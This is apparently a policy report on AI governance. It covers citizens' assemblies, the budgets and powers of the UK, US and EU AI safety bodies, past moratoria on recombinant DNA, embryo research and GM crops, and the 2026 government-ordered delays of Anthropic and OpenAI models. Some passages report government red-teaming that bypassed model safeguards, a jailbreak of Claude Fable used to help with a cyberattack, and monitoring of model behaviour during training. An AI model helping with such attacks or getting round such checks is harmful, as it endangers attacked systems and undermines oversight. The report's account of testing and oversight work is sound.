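Most of these cases lacked a mandate, meaning a decision-maker's commitment, made beforehand, to respond to the result. Anthropic had more than two years between its public constitution and the next one. Belgium's panel gave its views after the law was settled, and nobody had to respond to them. The EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva brought 40 citizens together in November 2025 and published their 20 proposals three months later in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Universities can run an assembly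 like this well, but they cannot carry out its proposals. An extra year would have changed none of this unless somebody with power had used it to commit to responding.

The Belgian organisers avoided specific recommendations because they feared that AI would change so fast that technical details would soon be obsolete. The resulting vision was so general that a government could agree with all of it without acting. Several members also felt that they knew too little about the economics of AI to reach a conclusion, and one abstained on the role of human judgement because he had struggled to take part in the debate. If AI had been changing more slowly, or the panel had met for longer, the members might have made recommendations specific enough for officials to accept or reject.

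### Objections to assemblies

Petit and Oleart mainly criticise the agenda. The Belgian organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, which excluded the question of whether it should develop. The organisers also stressed that Europe was falling behind America and China. Petit and Oleart call the outcome "citizenwashing", in which officials use the public's presence to legitimise a policy they had already chosen. In their reading, the panel's visions favoured investment, competitiveness and partnerships with business, much as EU policy did.

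The organisers say in their defence that an oversight committee watched the process, that members picked the themes, and that they began without a lecture on AI to avoid imposing a frame. The text also contains ideas that large technology companies would dislike, which is hard to reconcile with a panel that simply repeated the industry's views. Members suggested a tax on robots and payments to the artists whose work AI systems draw on, and they discussed making polluters pay for AI's energy use. But the complaint about the question is valid. No one at the Belgian, Taiwanese or Meta events asked participants whether AI should slow down, so neither campaigners for a slowdown nor their opponents can cite the results, including the rise in trust, as support. An assembly on the pace of AI would need supporters and opponents of a slowdown to agree on the question and choose the speakers together.

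Some critics object that the assemblies are too small. If 60 people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 for Taiwan's 447 participants. A group of 60 is therefore weak evidence for a claim such as "Belgians trust AI more after learning about it." But an assembly is also meant to find reasons and compromises that hold up when different kinds of people argue about them, and 60 people can do that, as 12 do on a jury.

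A worse problem is that people who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. About 7% of the Belgians who received a letter replied, as did fewer than 1% of the Taiwanese who received a text. Organisers can match volunteers to the population by age and region, but matching them by interest in the subject is much harder. Before the first Belgian session, members already rated their agreement that AI has many useful applications at an average of 4.9 out of 5. In Taiwan, 88% of those surveyed had a college degree and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, so the group does not fit Tang's description of it as "statistically the same" as the wider population. The best practical answer is that of the Belgian organisers, who sent half their letters to poorer households, paid members and provided childcare, though university graduates other than those from vocational colleges ended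 up slightly under-represented.

The last objection is that assemblies have no power. Weinberg describes the usual pattern, in which citizens deliberate, publish recommendations and then hear little or nothing back. He proposes that organisers and independent auditors use AI to compare recommendations with later laws, and publish what officials adopted or discarded. This would have settled some of the French dispute over how many recommendations were adopted. It would embarrass a government that ignored the recommendations, but would not require it to act on them.

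Belgium's small German-speaking region has a stronger model. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council there has set the topics for assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and explain any rejections. Elected members still make the final decision, which addresses the worry that a few dozen people chosen by lot might rule everyone else. A national parliament could make the same commitment on AI in a single vote, without waiting for companies to slow down.

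### The global assembly is still being planned

Landemore and Tang want a global assembly on AI, and a 2021 climate assembly is a partial precedent. A group of organisations randomly selected 100 points on the world map, weighted by population, and then chose one person by lot near each. The 100 members spent about 68 hours discussing the climate online and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow, though no government had agreed to respond to it.

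The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, which continues that work. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. Its secretariat, a British nonprofit called Connected by Data, was still interim. Interest in the idea far exceeds the resources for it. DemocracyNext, a group that promotes assemblies and suggests they could slow decisions about AI "just enough" to make them legitimate, says it has no active project on the subject.

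There is therefore neither a mandate nor preparation for a global assembly. If the UN gave one its mandate in January 2027 and the organisers followed France's timetable, the members would vote on their recommendations in about March 2028, four months after Guterres's deadline for a framework on AI.

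## How AI safety institutes have grown since 2023

A parliament that promised to act on citizens' recommendations about AI would need officials who can examine a model and require its developer to change it. Governments began setting up offices to do part of this work in 2023. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise the state on their risks. Britain and the United States both presented their institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Commission founded its AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

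AI safety institutes have existed for about three years, long enough to check whether governance capacity grows with time. An institute needs staff, money, technical skill, access to models, legal power, and independence from both AI companies and the politicians in office. Institutes of the same age differ enormously in these respects, which suggests that time alone does not supply them.

### Staff and money

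When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and is now called the AI Security Institute. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the science department it belongs to. The institute puts its budget at £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

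The American institute has changed its name twice, so this report calls it "the US centre". Congress gave the US centre $10 million in 2024. Two years later it still received $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and members of Congress complained about this in the U.S. House's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A loan from a fund for modernising government technology brings its budget to about $15 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calculates that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Congress's $10 million would pay 25 people the entry-level salary that Karpf quotes for Anthropic.

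Hardly anyone in Washington has argued in public for keeping the centre this small. The president's science adviser told a House hearing in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration then asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). OpenAI also asked for more money for the centre. House members drafted a bill with $100 million for it, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million in the narrower bill that advanced. In November 2026 the centre's budget was still $10 million.

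The EU's AI Office is larger, but before August 2026 only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The others do work such as promoting European AI. The Commission has since expanded the Office to about 165 people, according to the news site Forkast. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that only about 35 work on enforcement. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

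| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or founded | November 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Under a third of the UK institute's total | About 165, with about 35 on enforcement |
| Money per year | £66m, before the new £120m | $10m, or $15m with the loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | By legal right since August 2026 |
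| Power over companies | None | None | Can order changes and impose fines |
| Names so far | Two | Three | One |

### Skill and access

In 2023 governments mostly had to rely on companies' own accounts of what their newest models could do. By March 2026 the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the main developers. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the US centre.

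The institute's experts also try to get past models' safeguards. A *New York Times* reporter watched four of them try this on a chatbot in May 2026, in an account The Star reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When the chatbot refused to help with a biological weapon, they turned to an algorithm of their own. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the older model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the newer model's. The safeguards of every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, as CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported. Legislators could use such findings to set a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand expert attack, since the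 older model would satisfy a law that merely required safeguards.

British and American testers can also work together quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the two offices published a preliminary assessment that same month. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026). The testers did not need Moonshot's permission because anyone could download the model, but they do need permission to test the leading American models, which their makers keep on their own servers.

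Testing is also limited because an institute that examines a model shortly before release cannot see what the model does inside the company during training and internal testing. The trends report found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and no model behaved harmfully of its own accord in the institute's tests (Greenberg summarises the finding). Seven months later, the public learned about the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI.

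### Powers on paper and in practice

The British institute has no legal power over any company. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a bill within about a year to make the companies' testing agreements binding. Two years later there is no bill. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The government's answer, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), described the institute's research. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons in April 2026 that the institute's role was to build evidence and that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

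After the Hugging Face incident, a committee asked ministers, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The prime minister has so far kept to the voluntary approach. On 30 November he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily, and a company that expected a fine might stop.

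Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But the EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies have already put on the European market, so the Office may have to wait until after a release to see what the British institute sees before it.

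Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and she wants the Office's few enforcers to focus on the handful of companies with the most capable models. The Commission is still adding expertise. When enforcement began, it announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an engineering professor known for work on verifying and controlling AI systems (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). After three years, neither Britain nor the EU has a complete regulator, because Britain's testers lack powers and the EU has few testers.

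### New names and new masters

The US redirected its AI safety institute without abolishing it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and described it as industry's main point of contact in government (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The following March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, with spreading AI through the economy first and monitoring competition with China also included.

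The disruption got worse in 2026:

- In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked.
- In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.
- In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.
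- In July the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST has been filling in since, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the centre will tone down findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money. The centre's current mandate, published on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. That would make it hard for the centre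 to give a foreign parliament disinterested advice on whether to regulate.

The centre went on testing, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out after the order to stop publishing, so the ban was not total. Some of the capacity has also moved elsewhere. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency are responsible for the classified test that the administration ordered in June. The National Security Agency has far more money and security expertise than the centre ever had. The American state might therefore be able to find out more about AI in late 2026 than it could a year earlier.

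Secrecy makes that capacity much less useful for democracy. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish because outside researchers build on its results. Khanna, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary in August to justify the removals and the silence. Also in August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

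Britain also renamed its institute. In February 2025 Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*). The government said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its work, leaving out questions of fairness that a citizens' panel like Belgium's would have wanted answered. A former AI chief of the intelligence agency GCHQ became interim director in 2025 (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*), and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now run the institute.

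Yet the British institute kept growing through all this, so a new name or director does not in itself do much damage. It had long-term money and the prime minister's attention. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister on AI, and in September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026)). Burnham had them publish the letter the next day and called for an international agreement.

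Publishing the letter was useful to public debate, but the institute is still part of a government department, and no law guarantees its budget or its right to publish. A later prime minister who disliked such a letter could keep it private.

### Smaller institutes and their network

Five other countries set up smaller institutes. Japan opened one in February 2024 inside a government technology agency. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre in May 2024. Canada followed in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. South Korea opened its institute the same month at a state research laboratory, and India announced one in January 2025 that would link universities and other partners. These bodies mostly do research, write guidance and take part in joint tests. They don't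 have Britain's early access to the leading models, partly because almost all the companies that build them are American.

An international network was meant to make up for differences in size between institutes. Governments agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its ten members, including the EU and Kenya, first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The idea was that each institute would test models in its own languages and share the results, so that none had to do everything. The members ran joint exercises and learned, among other things, that small differences in how a test is set up can change its result. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name, too, dropped "safety", and the work had narrowed to the science of testing.

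The network cannot inspect a company or bind a member, so it falls far short of the oversight body Guterres has asked for. Britain is meanwhile acting outside the network. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise directly to other countries, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

### Growth in what they must oversee

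Favaro and Clark report that the length of tasks AI models can complete, a rough measure of AI progress, grew 180-fold in two years, from four minutes to twelve hours. In the British institute's tests, models succeeded at about a tenth of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and at half by late 2025. Over roughly the same period, the US centre's funding rose by at most half.

A 180-fold increase in task length makes some tests much more expensive, though it does not make a model 180 times harder to oversee. Suppose testers want to compare a model with people on 50 tasks and ask three experts to do each one. Four-minute tasks would take ten hours of expert time, while twelve-hour tasks would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person. Computing costs rise as well, because a model with a larger computing budget can work on a problem for longer and may get further. In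 July 2026 the British institute warned that lower-budget tests may therefore understate the cyber risks of a new model and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

Testers can lower the cost by giving some of this work to AI, though they then have to check the AI's marking. Even so, an office with a flat budget will examine each new generation of models less thoroughly than the last. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for what the administration has asked the US centre to do.

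A slowdown would do the most direct good in pre-release testing. The British institute has people, computers and methods, but it often lacks time with a finished model before release. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes would let it run longer tests, if the company gave it the model at the start. The US centre would benefit less, because extra weeks would not restore its right to publish or give it a director.

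Testing alone also cannot keep up if safety science lags, because an institute with ten times the staff could document the weaknesses of safety methods better without fixing them. In their letter, de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

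### Steady time or sudden events

Governments have tended to launch AI safety institutes around international summits. Britain and the United States launched theirs at Bletchley Park. Singapore's came during the Seoul summit, Canada's about a week before the San Francisco meeting and South Korea's about a week after it. India announced its institute less than two weeks before a summit in Paris. Ministers like to have something to announce when they meet, and an institute is easier and quicker to produce than a law.

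Events explain much of the later growth too. The additional £120 million for the British institute followed a summer of alarming incidents. The AI Office's powers took effect on a date set in the AI Act, and the Commission recruited as that date approached. In the US, neither a summit nor a deadline forced a decision on the centre's budget, and the appropriation did not change. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer to expect "punctuated equilibria", or long quiet periods followed by short bursts of change. He thought something frightening might suddenly create a lot of interest in strengthening the centre. The Hugging Face incident came soon afterwards, but four months later the centre had a new name and the same appropriation, so an alarming event evidently does not build capacity either unless somebody in power wants it to.

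Events gave the British institute its mandate and money, but it developed its skills in the quiet years that followed. Its trends report drew on two years of tests, which a minister could not have bought in October 2026. Its staff also needed time to write Inspect, the testing software the institute gives away, and to persuade companies that it would keep their secrets. If Britain had founded the institute only after the Hugging Face incident, the £120 million would have gone on recruitment.

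Quiet years build governance capacity only if governments leave an institute intact. Britain and the United States have both changed their governing party since 2023. In Britain, Labour kept the institute that a Conservative government had founded, and it has since survived another change of prime minister. In the United States, the second Trump administration kept the testers but took away much of their influence. Transformer reports that the US centre was only peripherally involved in the year's biggest decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which a group of presidential advisers and cabinet members made. Two countries are a small sample, and their politics differ in many other ways. But both started at the same time and had the same three years, so the amount of time can hardly explain the difference between them.

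The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House, would give the US centre some protection by writing its existing duties into law. An administration could still appoint a weak director, but it would find it harder to take the centre's work away altogether.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If governments hire too slowly, companies could bring in outside evaluators themselves. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei proposed in September 2026 would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. They would therefore see the training process, which testing before release does not reveal. By November Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators, Amodei writes, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

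The arrangement is attractive because it needs no vote, can start within weeks, and doesn't depend on civil service salaries. For a government with a $10 million testing office, it may be the only way to get experts inside several companies this year. President Trump seems to see it that way. In September he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will check that they do it, according to ABC News.

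Karpf's objections, that evaluators come by invitation and that somebody has to pay them, also apply when the White House makes the recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. That is too strong, because companies neither run nor choose the British institute, although it too works by agreement with them. The federation proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, which would settle the most awkward part of the relationship, which is who pays the evaluators.

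The June draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have taken a step in that direction by having the US centre license auditors. Every frontier company would have needed a licensed auditor, but none would have had to follow its auditor's recommendations. If a company was behaving dangerously, the auditor could only have told the public, which might have frightened investors and customers.

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds on a Friday that a company has skipped a promised test and plans to release its model on Monday. The EU's AI Office could demand an explanation and later impose a fine. Britain's institute could only ask the company to wait. In the United States, it is not clear who would handle the report. Embedded evaluators can do the work of inspectors a state lacks, but someone with legal authority has to receive their reports and act on them.

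They also come from the same small group of specialists that the institutes recruit from. If every frontier company took in a team of ten or twenty within a year, the evaluators would compete for staff with the British institute, and with the AI Office just as the Office tries to enforce its new powers.

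## What was done with time gained by past moratoria and by the delays of 2026

Biologists, farm ministers and diplomats have all had to decide what to do about a new technology while it was advancing, and some of them halted it before deciding. How they used that time is better evidence than forecasts of how societies would behave during an AI slowdown. AI has had its own delays since June 2026, when the US government held back two companies' new models. Both companies later slowed parts of their work.

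### Seven months without gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that spliced in genes from animal viruses.

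Berg and his colleagues also planned how the halt would end. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biology, to appoint a committee to assess the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting to be held in early 1975.

About 140 people came to that meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Nearly all were biologists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. In four days they agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, from ordinary hygiene to sealed rooms and bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, NIH issued guidelines that bound every researcher it funded.

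As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. It was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work and most of the American ones had the same funder. The public had almost no part in it. The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited the agenda to laboratory safety, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Congress considered about a dozen bills on the subject over the next few years and passed none. By then the dangers looked smaller than scientists had feared, and NIH was relaxing its guidelines.

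Ordinary citizens deliberated in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. In the summer of 1976 the city council halted such work for three months, later extending the halt, and the city appointed a board of residents to review the matter. Its members included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions, which the council made law in February 1977. This is probably the best example of a short halt that led to public deliberation and then to a law. The process took about seven months, but it concerned only one city and a few laboratories, and the council had given the board a specific question to answer.

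### Eight years of argument about embryos

Britain adopted a rule on human embryo research that has lasted more than thirty years, and it never halted the research. In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the government appointed a committee of 16 to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian. The committee took evidence from hundreds of organisations and individuals and reported in July 1984.

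The committee recommended that a new public body license all embryo research, and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation be a crime. At around 14 days the first trace of the body's axis appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock defended a fixed number of days partly because anyone can count them. Three members opposed any research on embryos.

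In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. The vote alarmed scientists, and within weeks two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied Warnock's limit and inspected clinics. Patients and researchers organised a campaign. The government consulted the public, then published a plan in 1987 with two versions of the main clause, one banning research and one permitting it. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to permit it, days after doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had screened for inherited disease. The resulting Act became law that November.

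The five years between the votes are good evidence that a legislature can change its mind if it has time, though some of the change may reflect turnout, since fewer than half of MPs voted in 1985. But Parliament could safely take eight years because no laboratory in the 1980s could keep an embryo alive for 14 days, the limit it was considering. Two teams came close in 2016 and stopped because of the rule. Legislators working on AI won't have that much time if models keep improving at anything like the present rate.

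### Europe stops approving modified crops

After October 1998 the EU approved no genetically modified (GM) plants for more than five years. Shoppers had turned against GM food, and supermarkets were removing it from their shelves. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any new approval until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. People call this the de facto moratorium because no law provided for it.

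The EU met the condition the five governments had named. Its institutions tightened the approval procedure in 2001, created the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess the risks, and in 2003 adopted two regulations on labelling and tracing, which applied from April 2004. A month later the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. Ministers had failed to agree on it, so the decision fell to the Commission.

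The Commission had proposed tightening the approval procedure in early 1998, before the last approval and the halt that followed. But the moratorium gave the seed companies and their supporters in government a strong reason to accept strict rules, because no new product could reach the market without those rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina added pressure in 2003 by taking the EU to the World Trade Organization, whose panel later found that the EU had delayed approvals unduly.

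Britain used the time better than most countries. The government and the industry agreed that nobody would grow GM crops commercially until scientists had compared them with ordinary ones in farmers' fields. The results, published in October 2003, showed that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than the ordinary fields, mainly because of the weedkillers farmers used with them, while GM maize did better. Collingridge's dilemma is that nobody knows a technology's effects until it is too late to change it. The trials partly answered it by showing some of the effects while the crops were still easy to withdraw.

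That summer the government also sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", with hundreds of local meetings. About 37,000 people returned feedback forms, most of them hostile to GM crops. The organisers separately recruited 77 people who had not sought out the debate. They were less decided at the start and became more worried about the risks as they learned more. The government approved one GM maize in March 2004 anyway, with conditions, and its maker soon withdrew it as uneconomic.

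The European moratorium on GM crops produced law, evidence and some public debate, but it did not settle the argument. European farmers have grown almost no GM crops since, and in 2015 the EU let each country ban growing them. Supporters of GM crops can fairly say that the temporary halt became permanent for most purposes, and opponents can reply that the public wanted this.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

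In May 2014 diplomats in Geneva began to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. They met under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the member states adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the group to draft the elements of an agreement in time for a conference in 2026. The talks have not produced a treaty in more than twelve years.

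Armies did not pause during the talks, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can keep following a target after losing contact with the operator. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any large military power can block a text, and Russia, India and the United States have all opposed binding rules at various times. Campaign groups speak at the meetings, but the public has no other role in them.

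The talks had a mandate, expert members and eventually a deadline, which shows that these are not enough to secure an agreement. Under the same convention, states agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had made much use of them and when few armies badly wanted them. In this comparison, the time available matters less than how much the strongest states would lose by agreeing.

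### What the productive cases shared

| | What stopped, and for how long | From start to binding rules | If nobody agreed on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment, 7 months | 23 months | Scientists feared that Congress would write stricter ones |
| Embryo research | Nothing | 8 years | MPs might have banned it |
| GM crops in the EU | New approvals, more than 5 years | More than 5 years | No new crop could be sold |
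| Autonomous weapons | Nothing | None after 12 years | Armies could carry on |

In the three productive cases, the NIH committee, Warnock's committee and the EU's institutions were responsible for writing rules and could submit drafts to people with the power to adopt them. The NIH and EU cases also had a set date or condition for ending the halt, while in Britain Parliament had shown that it might ban the research.

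The last column of the table seems to explain more. Biologists and seed companies wanted to carry on, and the lack of rules might have stopped them, so they worked for rules or at least put up with them. A government that wants autonomous weapons can wait, because it is free to build them as long as no treaty exists. By this reasoning, extra time produces rules when delay hurts those who want to go ahead.

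The drawback is that people who help write rules because they are impatient to resume will prefer rules that let them resume soon, and they will know more about the subject than anyone else involved. Asilomar took four days partly because the people who wanted the rules also wrote them. Cambridge's residents and Britain's MPs took longer and heard from more sides.

Britain's experience also suggests that a halt is not necessary. Parliament passed a detailed law on embryo research while the research continued, and a voluntary body applied the main rule in the meantime.

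### Two companies, two weeks each

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon got Fable to help with a cyberattack despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. The company switched both models off for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, officials let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

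Anthropic spent the time building new safeguards against the technique the Amazon researchers had used. The government's AI testing centre tested them, and Anthropic reported that the testers called them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic also promised the government more testing before future releases, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) is.

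A small public body therefore did use the time, but the public could not follow what it did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government never published its order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls are made for goods and information that cross a border, while Anthropic's model stayed on American servers and users abroad only accessed it remotely. The deal left open whether the law covers such access, which risks justify stopping a model, and how flawed a safeguard can acceptably be, since none is perfect. A legislature would be the natural place to settle these questions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concluded that the market had returned to where it was before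 the government intervened, apart from the promise of closer cooperation.

OpenAI's delay began before Anthropic's had ended. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration was still building a framework for testing new models, and the delay served as a substitute. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from others.

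The wider release followed two weeks later, on 9 July. By then the testing centre had examined the model, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Accounts differed on whether the administration had approved the release. A source told Axios that it had given OpenAI the green light, while a White House official said that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. If the official is right, the next company could refuse a similar delay.

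Opponents used the same weeks to make their case. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the country would depart from its strategy of innovation "at our peril". The only decision-makers were a few officials who could be persuaded in private or on social media, so he did not need to win over a committee.

As with any deployment delay, the public learned nothing from the models while they were unavailable. The Amazon researchers found the flaw in Fable only because they could use the model.

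### The companies slow themselves down

OpenAI next slowed its own work, announcing on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra. This means roughly that the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's own safety rules required it to strengthen its safeguards before continuing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told the administration voluntarily. The government had briefed some companies on its testing framework that week, but had not settled how long a review would take or who would see the models.

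OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. During the halt, its engineers cut the riskier experiments off from the internet and extended the automated monitoring of model behaviour. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and it adds roughly a fifth to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

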